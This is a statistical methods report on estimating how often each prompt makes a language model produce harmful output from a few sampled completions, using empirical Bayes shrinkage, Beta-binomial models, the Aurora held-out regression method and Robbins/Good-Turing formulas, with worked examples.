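# Estimating each prompt's rate of harmful output from a few samples, using empirical Bayes shrinkage

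## Harm rates, repeated samples and shrinkage

In a safety evaluation of a language model, the evaluator usually sends the model a list of prompts and has a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model, label each response (a completion) harmful or harmless. The same model can answer the same prompt harmlessly nine times and harmfully the tenth, so estimating how often each prompt leads to harm is more useful than relying on one label. An evaluation may need hundreds of these estimates, each based on only a few completions. Since the 1950s, statisticians have had a family of methods for this kind of problem, which use the results on all the prompts to improve the estimate for each one.

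### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. In the paper's toy example, four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so the software draws a token other than the most likely one more than a third of the time. The model computes the next scores from the text including the drawn token, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the completion. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0.5 the most likely token's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2.0 it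 falls to 0.453.

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and the output should in theory never vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. Providers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the scores because the chip rounds as it goes. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest.

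Safety labels change from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four mid-sized models on 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds each, and had a judge label every completion as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the five labels disagreed for 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, they still disagreed for 4.9% to 12.0%, though part of that disagreement came from inconsistent judging. All five labels agreed for most prompts, but five matching labels are weaker evidence of a stable outcome than they seem.

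### The harm rate, and how little five samples reveal

For a fixed model, settings and judge, the harm rate p_i of prompt i is the probability that the judge labels one freshly sampled completion harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the corresponding rate for any behaviour that a judge can mark yes or no. The harm rate is unknown but fixed, so it stays the same even when repeated samples get different labels.

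Suppose the evaluator has N prompts and samples K completions, or replicates, for each. The obvious estimate of p_i is the raw rate, the number of harmful completions divided by K. Angell and colleagues note that existing evaluations draw only one or a few completions per prompt, and their measurements suggest how much harmful output this can miss. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when they took a single completion at the top-scoring setting. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Many prompts evidently have harm rates that are small but not zero.

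With K = 5 samples, a prompt whose harm rate is 10% produces no harmful completions in 59% of runs (0.9 to the fifth power). In another 33% of runs, exactly one completion is harmful, so the raw rate is 20%. In the remaining 8%, the raw rate is 40% or more. Because five samples allow only raw rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, the estimate always differs from the true rate by at least ten percentage points.

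The size of the error follows from a short calculation. One outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), and averaging K independent outcomes divides the variance by K. The raw rate of prompt i therefore has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K, which is also the formula that Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use for the success rate of an AI agent on one task. The standard deviation is its square root:

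| Harm rate | Chance of no harm in 5 completions | Standard deviation of the raw rate, K = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 4.4 points |
| 5% | 77% | 9.7 points |
| 10% | 59% | 13.4 points |
| 20% | 33% | 17.9 points |
| 50% | 3% | 22.4 points |

Halving the standard deviation of the estimate takes four times as many completions. For a prompt with a 10% harm rate, reducing it to 3 percentage points takes K = 100 completions. With 500 prompts, the evaluator needs to generate and judge 50,000 completions.

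The noise is also heteroskedastic, meaning that its variance differs from prompt to prompt, because the variance depends on p_i. At the same K, a prompt with a 50% harm rate has about 25 times the noise variance of one with a 1% rate. Unequal K also makes the variance differ. Kher and colleagues, for instance, sample more completions for prompts whose status is still uncertain, and a prompt with a 10% harm rate has a quarter of the noise variance with 20 completions that it has with five.

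The evaluator also can't look up the noise level, because it depends on the rate being estimated. Substituting the raw rate for p_i in the formula fails badly for a zero-count prompt (one with no harmful completions among its K samples), because the estimated variance is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn of the same problem with benchmark scores in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*: the usual error bar has zero width when all outcomes are the same.

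### Borrowing from the other prompts

If 500 prompts all have a harm rate of exactly 10%, then with K = 5, about 295 of them will show no harmful completions, 164 will show one, and 41 will show two or more. Those 41 have the highest raw rates, but they are no more dangerous than the others. In general, the variance of the raw rates is the sum of the between-prompt variance, which is the variance of the true harm rates, and the average noise variance, as Milletarì and Kundu's decomposition implies. Here the between-prompt variance is zero, so all of the spread is noise. Real prompt sets lie somewhere between this case and one where all of the spread comes from differences in the true rates, and the results on all the prompts together help estimate how much of the spread is noise.

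To use that information, statisticians assume that harm rates follow a distribution across prompts, called the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the outcomes on one prompt to give an updated distribution for that prompt's rate. The mean of this updated distribution, called the posterior mean, has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate if the prior is known.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example prior in which three quarters of tasks have a success rate of 0.2 and one quarter have 0.8. If these are treated as harm rates and K = 5, a prompt with no harmful completions has a posterior mean of 0.20, because no prompt in this population has a lower rate. Two harmful completions out of five give 0.25, three give 0.54 and five give 0.80. Shrinkage means moving a noisy estimate towards what the other prompts would lead us to expect, which need not be an even pull towards the average.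 The average harm rate here is 0.35, but the raw rate of 0.40 moves past it to 0.25. This happens because the population has only two rates, and two harmful completions out of five are much more likely to come from a 0.2 prompt than from a 0.8 prompt.

The evaluator doesn't know the prior, so empirical Bayes methods use the data on all the prompts together to estimate it, or to directly estimate the rule it implies.

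The idea has two origins. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave an early example in 1951, which Koenker and Gu (2024) retell in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*. Each of many noisy observations measures a true value of either −1 or +1. Guessing each value from the sign of its own observation is wrong about 16% of the time. But if three quarters of the true values are +1, we can estimate that share from the average of all the observations, and a rule that favours +1 then cuts the error rate by about a fifth. Robbins set out the general theory in 1956 under the name empirical Bayes. That same year, Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, reached a related result that surprised many statisticians: when estimating three or more normal means at once, using each observation as the estimate of its own mean is never the best choice for total squared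 error. Stein's argument covered a loosely specified class of better estimators, as Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) describe, and in 1961 James and Stein gave the specific formula now named after them.

### The James-Stein estimator

Let Y_1 to Y_N be one noisy measurement for each of N units, with normally distributed noise of the same known variance σ² throughout. Write S for the sum of the squared measurements. The James-Stein estimate for unit i is

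(1 − (N − 2)σ²/S) × Y_i

Every measurement shrinks towards zero by the same proportion. The proportion is large when the measurements are barely more spread out than noise alone would make them, and small when S is large. Koenker and Gu derive the formula as an empirical Bayes rule. With a normal prior centred on zero, the posterior mean is Y_i times a constant that depends on the prior's variance, and the constant is estimated from S. A variant that is more natural for harm rates shrinks towards the average of the measurements instead of zero. It replaces N − 2 with N − 3, and S with the sum of the squared distances from the average.

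With three or more units, the shrunken estimates are guaranteed to have a strictly lower expected total squared error than the unshrunk measurements, whatever the true values are. This doesn't require the true values to follow a normal prior. Rasmusen explains that shrinkage always makes an estimate less variable, which can lower the squared error even though it introduces a bias. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for any single unit may be worse.

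An example with ten prompts and K = 5 shows both effects. Six prompts show no harm, three show one harmful completion and one shows two, so the average raw rate is 0.10. For simplicity, the noise variance is set to 0.018 for all of them, which is the right value for a 10% prompt. The variant formula then keeps 30% of each prompt's distance from the average. The zero-count prompts move up to 0.07, those with one harmful completion move down to 0.13, and the one with two moves from 0.40 to 0.19. If the true harm rate is 0.08 for the first nine prompts and 0.40 for the last, shrinkage lowers the total squared error from 0.082 to 0.052. But it understates the rate of the one seriously dangerous prompt by 21 percentage points, when the raw rate happened to be exactly right. A safety evaluator may not want to accept that error in exchange for a lower total.

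The pretence about the noise matters too. Five-sample harm counts are far from normal, and their variance is neither known nor equal across prompts.

### The Beta-binomial model

A model built for counts avoids some of this. In the Beta-binomial model the prior is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Given its harm rate, a prompt's count of harmful completions is binomial, like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. Kher and colleagues use the well-known consequence that the updated distribution is again a Beta, with parameters a + count and b + K − count. The posterior mean is therefore

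(a + count)/(a + b + K)

The prior acts like a + b extra completions, of which a were harmful. If a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the prior's average harm rate is 10%. With K = 5, a prompt with no harmful completions gets an estimate of 5%, one with a single harmful completion gets 15%, and one with two gets 25%. With K = 50, a prompt with no harmful completions gets 0.9%, because the 50 clean samples outweigh the prior's five extra completions. The method works unchanged when K differs between prompts, and the binomial part of the model already accounts for noise that depends on the rate.

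The formula doesn't specify how to choose a and b. Bowyer and colleagues use a = b = 1, a flat prior, for the average score on a benchmark. For a single prompt with no harm in five completions, the flat prior gives an estimate of 1/7, or 14%, almost three times the 5% obtained above from the same data. Ordinary Bayesian statistics fixes a and b beforehand, while empirical Bayes fits them to the counts of all N prompts. With so few samples per prompt, the estimate for a zero-count prompt depends heavily on the prior, and therefore on how a and b are fitted.

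### What "no prior is assumed" means

Even a well-fitted Beta distribution may have the wrong shape. For example, it could not reproduce the two-point population above. Some empirical Bayes methods therefore estimate the distribution of harm rates from the data without first choosing a family of curves. That distribution still determines the best estimate, so it is a little misleading when users of these methods say that they assume no prior. Koenker and Gu describe one such method, which searches all possible distributions for the one that makes the observed data most likely.

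The prior in this sense need not involve any belief about how the prompts arose. Koenker and Gu give a theorem about rules that apply the same function to each unit's data. The average expected error of such a rule equals the error computed with the actual collection of true values as the prior. For an evaluation, the prior can therefore be the histogram of the N true harm rates, which cannot be observed directly. This histogram is specific to one set of prompts and one model, and changing either can change it, as Milletarì and Kundu note for agents and tasks.

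Learning the prior this way still requires knowing the form of the noise. *Empirical Bayes mean estimation with nonparametric errors via order statistic regression* (Ignatiadis, Saha and colleagues, 2021) introduces Aurora, a method that also removes this requirement by predicting one replicate of each unit from the others.

In principle, Aurora suits safety evaluation well, because the noise is unequal and the distribution of harm rates is unknown. But harm labels are awkward data, since each replicate is 0 or 1, K may be as small as five, and many prompts have only 0s. Can Aurora, or a simpler related method, estimate the harm rate of each prompt or model from a few completions better than the raw rate or a Beta-binomial fit does?

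## Theory: predicting a held-out sample from the others

Shrinkage requires a way to tell how much of the spread in the measurements is noise. The James-Stein formula assumes the noise variance is known, and the Beta-binomial model gets it from the binomial formula. Aurora uses neither a known variance nor the binomial formula, and it works for any numerical measurement. Let μ_i be the true mean of unit i, which is the harm rate p_i when the units are prompts and the measurements are harm labels.

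### Why one observation per unit is not enough

Suppose the true means follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance A, and each unit gives one measurement with normal noise of variance σ². The posterior mean is then the measurement times A/(A + σ²). But the measurements follow a normal distribution with variance A + σ², so even with infinitely many units, we can estimate only the sum of the two variances. If that sum is 4, A could be 3 and σ² could be 1, in which case the best rule keeps 75% of each measurement, or A could be 1 and σ² could be 3, in which case it keeps 25%. As Ignatiadis and colleagues point out, the James-Stein formula avoids this problem only because σ² is given, so A can be estimated by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measurements.

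A second independent measurement of each unit makes it possible to estimate A and σ² separately. The two measurements have the same true mean but independent noise, so their covariance across units is A, and half their average squared difference is σ². Aurora extends this idea to cases where neither the true means nor the noise is normally distributed.

### Two replicates

Let X and Y be two replicates of the same unit, with true mean μ, and let α stand for everything else about the unit that affects its noise, such as the variance. Aurora rests on the identity E[Y | X] = E[μ | X]. The left side is the average second replicate among units with a given first replicate, which we can estimate from data. The right side is the posterior mean given X, which involves a quantity nobody observes. The proof takes three steps:

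1. E[Y | X] = E[ E[Y | μ, α, X] | X ], because averaging in two stages gives the same answer as averaging once.
2. This equals E[ E[Y | μ, α] | X ]. **This step uses conditional independence**: for a unit with known μ and α, the value of X carries no further information about Y.
3. This equals E[μ | X], because μ is by definition the mean of Y for that unit.

So we can estimate μ by fitting a function that predicts Y from X across all N units and using its prediction for each unit. This is the simplest form of held-out regression. Y is a noisy measurement of any single unit's μ, but the noise is unrelated to X and averages out over many units.

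In the normal example with A = 3 and σ² = 1, the regression line has slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 3/4, which is the correct shrinkage factor. The slope is below 1 even though X and Y have the same distribution, because units with a high X tend to have had some luck in X, and that luck doesn't carry over to Y. Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, warn against inferring a slope of 1 from the identical distributions.

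The regression need not be a straight line. Ignatiadis and colleagues also consider true means of −3, 0 and 3 in equal shares, with noise variance 1. The posterior mean at X = 1 is then 0.55, because such a unit most likely has a true mean of 0. At X = 2 it is 2.45, which is further from zero than the measurement. The best straight line gives 0.86 and 1.71, which is too high at X = 1 and too low at X = 2. A flexible regression with enough units would recover the curve without the three groups being specified in advance.

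The identity is much older than Aurora. Ignatiadis and colleagues credit it to a 1967 paper by Richard Krutchkoff, who called the second measurement a supplementary sample. *Supplementary sample nonparametric empirical Bayes in a quality control situation* (Gabbert and Krutchkoff, 1970) applied a modified version to factory monitoring. In the paper's simulations, this version usually detected a fault sooner than the classical procedure.

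### The algorithm for K replicates

With more than two replicates, Aurora holds out one at a time:

1. Pick a position j from 1 to K. For every unit, set aside replicate j as Y.
2. Sort the unit's other K − 1 replicates from smallest to largest. These sorted values are its order statistics.
3. Across all N units, regress Y on the K − 1 sorted values, using any regression method.
4. Feed each unit's own sorted values into the fitted function to get a prediction for that unit.
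5. Repeat for every j, and average the K predictions for each unit.

Suppose a judge scores the severity of each completion from 0 to 10, and one prompt's four completions score 7, 1, 4 and 2. When j = 1, the value to predict is 7 and the sorted predictors are 1, 2 and 4. If the regression over all prompts gives the rule 0.5 + 0.2 × smallest + 0.3 × middle + 0.2 × largest, the prediction for this prompt is 2.1. If the other three regressions give the same rule (in practice they would differ slightly), the other predictions are 3.5, 2.7 and 3.3. The final estimate is the average of the four predictions, 2.9, compared with a plain average of 3.5 for the scores.

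Sorting a prompt's scores loses no information about the prompt because the replicates are exchangeable. Whatever the values of μ and α, the scores 1, 2 and 4 were equally likely to arrive in any of their six possible orders. The order statistics are therefore sufficient, and the posterior mean given the sorted values equals the posterior mean given the original list.

Sorting also makes simple regressions more useful. Unsorted replicates are interchangeable, so with enough data a linear regression gives them all the same weight, and its prediction depends only on their average. After sorting, the regression can give the smallest and largest values different weights.

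*Fully Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation via Projection Pursuit* (Johns, 1985) already described most of this method, building on Johns's 1957 paper. Johns held out each observation in turn, sorted the rest and averaged the predictions. The main difference in procedure is that Johns fit a single regression to all N × K held-out values, while Aurora fits K separate ones. Johns used projection pursuit, a flexible method that fits curves to weighted sums of the predictors. Ignatiadis and colleagues, who came across the 1985 paper as a forgotten and uncited manuscript, showed that much simpler regressions are enough.

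Johns also tried the method on yes/no data from the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players, using their averages over the rest of the season as the true rates. The mean squared error was 0.0042 for the raw averages, 0.0012 for Stein's estimator and 0.0011 for Johns's method. I would not read much into the small improvement on Stein's estimator, because the fitted rule gave a player who had hit .156 a higher estimate (.283) than one who had hit .244 (.254). With only 18 players, a flexible regression can easily produce a pattern like that from noise.

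### How close Aurora gets to the best possible estimate

The theorems compare Aurora with three benchmarks. R_K is the expected squared error of the posterior mean given all K replicates, which no estimator can beat. R_(K−1) is the same quantity with one replicate fewer. R_avg is the error of an ideal Aurora, whose regressions have found the exact posterior mean given K − 1 replicates and which averages its K predictions. Ignatiadis and colleagues prove that R_avg lies between R_K and R_(K−1), and that averaging always reduces the error unless the K predictions for a given unit are identical.

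Their Theorem 3 bounds the expected squared error of the real Aurora, averaged over units, by

R_K + 2(R_avg − R_K) + 2E

R_K is the error that would remain even if the prior and the noise were known. The middle term is the extra error from splitting the data, since each prediction ignores one replicate. E is the estimation error, the average squared distance between Aurora's estimates and those of the ideal version. It covers only the units in the dataset, which are easier to predict for than new ones. The factors of 2 come from a general inequality used in the proof, so the true error may be well below the bound.

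Theorem 4 shows that the estimation error can vanish without any assumption about the shape of the prior or the noise. It applies to nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a unit's held-out replicate by averaging the held-out replicates of the k units with the most similar sorted values. If k grows with N but k/N shrinks to zero, Aurora's error converges to R_avg. The only moment condition is that the true means and replicates have finite variance.

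Johns had stated a weaker result, that the limiting error lies between R_K and R_(K−1). It strictly applied only when each unit's estimate came from a regression on the other units, but Johns thought it plausible that the simpler procedure would work too. Theorem 4 confirms this for nearest neighbours. But it gives no rate of convergence, so an evaluator with 500 prompts can't use it to calculate the remaining error.

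### Linear regression and the estimators it covers

Linear regression gives a more usable guarantee. The resulting method, which Ignatiadis and colleagues call Auroral, predicts the held-out replicate by a constant plus a weighted sum of the sorted values. Many familiar estimators have this form. With K = 6, five values remain after one is held out, and the weights are:

| Estimator | Constant | Smallest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Largest |
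| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean (drops both extremes) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Midrange | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean, shrunk 70% of the way to 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Shrinking an estimator towards a fixed point only rescales its weights and changes the constant, so the shrunken versions of all these estimators are also linear in the sorted values. The evaluator doesn't have to choose among them, because the regression estimates the weights.

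Write L_(K−1) for the lowest expected squared error that any such weighted sum of K − 1 sorted replicates can reach. Theorem 5 bounds the error of Auroral by

L_(K−1) + C × K/N

where C is a bound on the variance of the held-out replicate given the others. The second term is the cost of estimating K coefficients from N units. Under a weaker condition, finite fourth moments, the excess shrinks with the square root of K/N instead.

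As N grows, Auroral does at least as well as the best of the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and their James-Stein versions, each computed from K − 1 replicates. The theorem does not include any gain from averaging the K predictions. Ignatiadis and colleagues state the result more broadly in the abstract of the published paper, where they write that Auroral "provably matches" these estimators.

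For outcomes between 0 and 1, C is at most 1/4. With 500 prompts and K = 5, the excess is at most 0.0025. By comparison, the raw rate has a noise variance of 0.018 for a prompt with a 10% rate of harmful output. With 50 prompts the bound rises to 0.025, which is too large to guarantee any improvement for such prompts.

The supplement to the Aurora paper gives the exact error that estimation adds under the normal model. With A = σ² = 1, K = 5 and N = 50, and before averaging over held-out replicates, estimating the coefficients adds 0.080 to Auroral's error. Regressing on the plain mean of the other replicates, as Coey and Cunningham do, needs only two coefficients and adds 0.032. James-Stein with a known noise variance adds 0.001. The plain mean of five replicates has an error of 0.200, so the error added by assuming nothing is substantial with 50 units. With 500 units, all three added errors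 are a tenth as large.

The sorted values can contain information that the mean loses. If the noise variance differs between units, the spread of a unit's replicates indicates how far to trust them. The shape of the noise also matters. Ignatiadis and colleagues prove that when K and N both grow, with N growing much faster, Auroral does as well for smooth, symmetric noise as an estimator designed for that shape. For uniform noise, its error falls as 1/K², while the error of any method that averages the replicates first falls no faster than 1/K. These results are for large K, though. With K = 2, holding out one replicate leaves only one value, so there is nothing to sort.

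### The price of splitting when K is 2 or 3

Ignatiadis and colleagues describe the splitting cost as typically negligible, because in regular problems it shrinks faster than the error itself as K grows. Their formulas for the normal model show how this works out for small K. With A = σ² = 1 and unlimited units, the expected squared errors are:

| K | Best possible with K replicates | Aurora, averaged | Aurora, one held-out position only |
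| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.200 |

Averaging recovers most of the loss. The remaining loss comes from shrinking too much. With K = 2, the regression multiplies by one half, which is right for a single replicate, but the average of two should be multiplied by two thirds. The same formulas imply that the remaining loss in the normal model is at most 1/(4K(K − 1)) of the best possible error for any A and σ², or 12.5% for K = 2 and about 4% for K = 3.

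The gap from the best possible rule can be much larger in other populations. In the three-group example, with K = 2 and unlimited units, the best rule using both replicates has an error of about 0.15. Ideal Aurora has 0.33, and Auroral has 0.49, barely better than the plain mean's 0.50. Two replicates together usually identify a unit's group, but one alone often doesn't, so averaging two guesses that each use one replicate is less accurate than using both replicates at once. "Near-Bayes optimal" is therefore a fair description for moderate K, but it may not hold with two or three completions per prompt.

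Splitting the data again in different ways can't remove this limitation. Repeated splits reduce the variability that comes from any particular split, but they reuse the same data and add no independent information. Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2025) make this point in *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users.

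Holding out less data gives better predictions but makes the regression harder to fit. Coey and Cunningham, who can divide each experiment's users in any proportion, calculate that 80 to 90% of the data should go to the predictor part when there are 100 to 200 experiments and the true variance is one to three times the noise variance. Holding out one replicate of five or ten gives these proportions, but with K = 2 the split has to be even. They also find that with 100 experiments and a true variance only a tenth of the noise variance, moving every estimate all the way to the common average beats any split, though the loss from a moderate split is small.

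If the form of the noise is known, even a single measurement can be split. In *Empirical Bayes estimation via data fission*, Ignatiadis and Sun (2024) add artificial noise to a normal measurement in two different ways, so that the two results are independent given the true mean. They tested this on 1,000 units in three groups, spaced as in the example above. The raw measurements had an error of 1.00, and the best possible rule had an error of 0.59. Aurora reached 0.69 when the held-out part carried 4% of the information and 0.64 when it carried 14%. A method that searches over all priors and uses the known noise distribution reached 0.60, so using the noise model directly works better than holding data out when the model is right.

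### What the theorems assume

Aurora does without a model of the prior or the noise, but it still needs four conditions.

The second step of the proof requires a unit's replicates to be independent and identically distributed given that unit. If something shifts all of a prompt's completions in the same direction during one run, the regression counts that shift as part of the true mean and shrinks too little.

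The units must be exchangeable. In the theorems, they are independent draws from one population. An evaluator can still apply the method to a mix of two very different prompt sets, but each prompt's estimate then depends on data from both sets.

Every unit must have the same K, because the regression needs the same number of predictors in every row. Johns mentioned ad hoc remedies for unequal numbers but called the best approach an open question. The problem arises in evaluations that sample more completions for uncertain prompts.

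Finally, the true means and the replicates must have finite variance, which harm labels always satisfy.

### Side information and other targets

Because Aurora is a regression, it can also use predictors such as a prompt's topic or length. The identity still holds as long as the held-out replicate is independent of the added information given the unit. A predictor computed from all K completions would break this condition because it would depend on the held-out completion, which is the regression's target.

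Coey and Cunningham tested their method on 226 experiments with Facebook's News Feed, estimating each change's effect on the number of posts. With 24% of the data as the predictor part, a linear regression on the same metric, averaged over repeated splits, had 28% less squared prediction error than the raw estimates, while James-Stein had 32% less. The regression beat James-Stein only when they added 23 other metrics, such as likes and comments, which brought the reduction to 44%. Most of the advantage over James-Stein therefore came from the side information, not the splitting. Ignatiadis and Wager, in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, give another method for combining noisy results with covariates that also accepts any predictive model.

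The evaluator can also estimate the mean of some function h of a replicate, E[h(Z)], by replacing the held-out value Y with h(Y) and leaving the predictors alone. If a judge gives severity scores, h can be 1 for scores above 8 and 0 otherwise, and the regression estimates how often each prompt produces a severe completion. The predictors are still the full scores, so a prompt whose completions score 7 and 8 can get a higher estimate than one whose completions all score 0, even though neither prompt has a score above 8. To estimate each prompt's noise variance, the evaluator can hold out two replicates and use half their squared difference as the target.

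## Theory: the same method when each output is harmful or not

Ignatiadis and colleagues built Aurora for numerical measurements, and much of its appeal is that it adapts to noise whose distribution is unknown. Harm labels are either 0 or 1, which reduces the method to a short formula. An evaluator can compute it by hand from a table of how many prompts had no harmful completions, how many had one, and so on. The derivation below is this report's own and starts from the algorithm in the previous section.

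### Sorting labels is the same as counting them

With K = 5 and one completion held out, the other four labels, sorted from smallest to largest, can form only five patterns: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. The largest value is 1 exactly when at least one of the four completions was harmful, the second largest is 1 exactly when at least two were, and so on. The sorted values therefore carry the same information as the number of harmful completions among the four, which I'll write as s.

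Auroral, the linear version of Aurora, predicts the held-out label as a constant plus a weighted sum of these four indicators. When s = 0, the prediction is just the constant, and each additional harmful completion adds one more weight. With five adjustable numbers and five possible values of s, the regression can produce any set of five predictions. Least squares therefore sets the prediction for each s to the average held-out label among prompts with that s.

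Being able to choose between a mean, a median and a trimmed mean does not help when each label is 0 or 1. The median of five labels is 1 if three or more are harmful and 0 otherwise, and the trimmed mean and midrange also depend only on the number of harmful labels. If the completions are independent and share one harm rate, that number contains all the information the labels have about the rate. There is also no unknown noise shape to adapt to, because a label with mean p must be 1 with probability p.

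Auroral still needs no prior when each output is labeled harmful or not, and its guarantee is stronger than in the general case. For arbitrary measurements, the theorem on linear regression shows only that Auroral's error approaches L_(K−1), the lowest error of any weighted sum of K − 1 sorted values. For labels, every function of the count of harmful completions is such a weighted sum, so L_(K−1) equals R_(K−1), the lowest error that any rule can reach with K − 1 completions. Auroral's error exceeds R_(K−1) by at most K/(4N), whatever the distribution of harm rates. This bound is 0.00125 for N = 1,000 prompts and K = 5.

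### The formula

A completion's position in the list is arbitrary, so the simplest approach is to pool all N × K held-out labels into one regression, as Johns did.

Let n(t) be the number of prompts with t harmful completions out of K. If we hold out one of a prompt's t harmful completions, t − 1 harmful ones remain among the others. If we hold out one of its K − t harmless completions, t remain. Now collect all the held-out labels that have exactly s harmful completions beside them. Each prompt with s + 1 harmful completions contributes s + 1 of these labels, all equal to 1. Each prompt with s harmful completions contributes K − s of them, all equal to 0. The average is

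m(s) = (s + 1) n(s + 1) / [(s + 1) n(s + 1) + (K − s) n(s)]

A prompt with t harmful completions gets the prediction m(t − 1) in t of the K rounds and m(t) in the other K − t. Its final estimate is therefore

(t/K) × m(t − 1) + (1 − t/K) × m(t)

These estimates always lie between 0 and 1. Their average over all prompts equals the overall raw rate, because the fitted values from least squares with a constant term have the same mean as the target.

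### Robbins's formula and Good-Turing estimation

The formula is a close relative of one from 1956. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, considered many sets of r yes/no trials, each set with its own unknown success rate. In the terms used here, let f_K(t) be the share of prompts with t harmful completions out of K. If a prompt has s + 1 harmful completions out of K, its last completion is one of them with probability (s + 1)/K. The share of prompts with s harmful completions among the first K − 1 and a harmful one at the end is thus f_K(s + 1) × (s + 1)/K. Dividing by the share with s harmful completions among the first K − 1 gives the chance that the last one is harmful given the earlier ones, which is the posterior mean:

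[(s + 1)/K] × f_K(s + 1) / f_(K−1)(s)

This expression does not contain the prior, and we can estimate both shares by counting. Robbins took the denominator from the first K − 1 trials of each set. If we instead average over all K choices of which trial to leave out, the expression becomes m(s).

Robbins also estimated each unit's rate from only its first K − 1 trials, so the estimate depends on the order of the outcomes. In the example below, a prompt whose only harmful completion came last would get an estimate of about 0.011, and one whose only harmful completion came first would get about 0.167. Averaging the estimates over every choice of held-out trial gives both prompts 0.136. Robbins wrote that it was "by no means clear" that the 1956 estimator was the best of its kind, and this averaging is a simple way to improve it.

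For a zero-count prompt, the estimate is

m(0) = n(1) / [n(1) + K n(0)]

This is a form of Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Its best-known use is to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen so far. For prompts, a first harmful completion corresponds to a new species. Counting the prompts with exactly one harmful completion shows how often a prompt with K − 1 harmless completions produced a harmful one on the remaining try.

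The estimate for zero-count prompts tends to be slightly too high, because m(0) is the average harm rate after K − 1 clean completions and these prompts have had K. Averaging over held-out positions usually recovers most of the information lost by splitting, but it doesn't help here because all K predictions for a zero-count prompt are the same. Conversely, estimates for prompts with K harmful completions out of K tend to be too low.

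### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose an evaluator samples five completions for each of 1,000 prompts and finds 900, 50, 20, 12, 8 and 10 prompts with zero to five harmful completions. That makes 208 harmful completions out of 5,000, an overall rate of 0.0416. Holding out each completion in turn gives the following:

| Harmful among the other four (s) | Held-out completions | Harmful ones | m(s) |
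| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,550 | 50 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 240 | 40 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 96 | 36 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 56 | 32 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 58 | 50 | 0.862 |

For a prompt with two harmful completions, the final estimate is 0.4 × 0.167 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.292. The next table compares the results with two alternatives that both use the Beta-binomial formula, (a + count)/(a + b + K):

| Harmful out of 5 | Prompts | Raw rate | Held-out regression | Fitted Beta | Uniform prior |
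| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.171 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.292 | 0.334 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.454 | 0.497 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.862 | 0.823 | 0.857 |
| Average | | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.173 |

The fitted Beta column uses the Beta distribution that matches the estimated mean and variance of the harm rates. The mean is 0.0416. Averaging t(t − 1)/(K(K − 1)) over prompts gives an estimate of 0.0204 for the mean squared harm rate, so the between-prompt variance is 0.0204 − 0.0416² = 0.0187. This mean and variance give a = 0.047 and b = 1.088. The resulting estimates rise linearly, by 0.163 for each additional harmful completion.

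### Does the freedom from a prior help?

In this example it is hard to tell. The fitted Beta predicts about 904, 42, 22, 14, 10 and 8 prompts at the six counts, which is close to what the evaluator observed (a chi-squared statistic of 3.2 with three degrees of freedom, well within what chance would produce). The values of m(s) are also noisy because few prompts have intermediate counts. The standard errors are 0.037 for m(1), 0.086 for m(2) and 0.112 for m(3). Most of the differences between the two columns are therefore no bigger than we would expect from noise. About half of the gap for zero-count prompts comes from splitting, because the same fitted Beta gives 0.009 after four clean completions and 0.008 after five.

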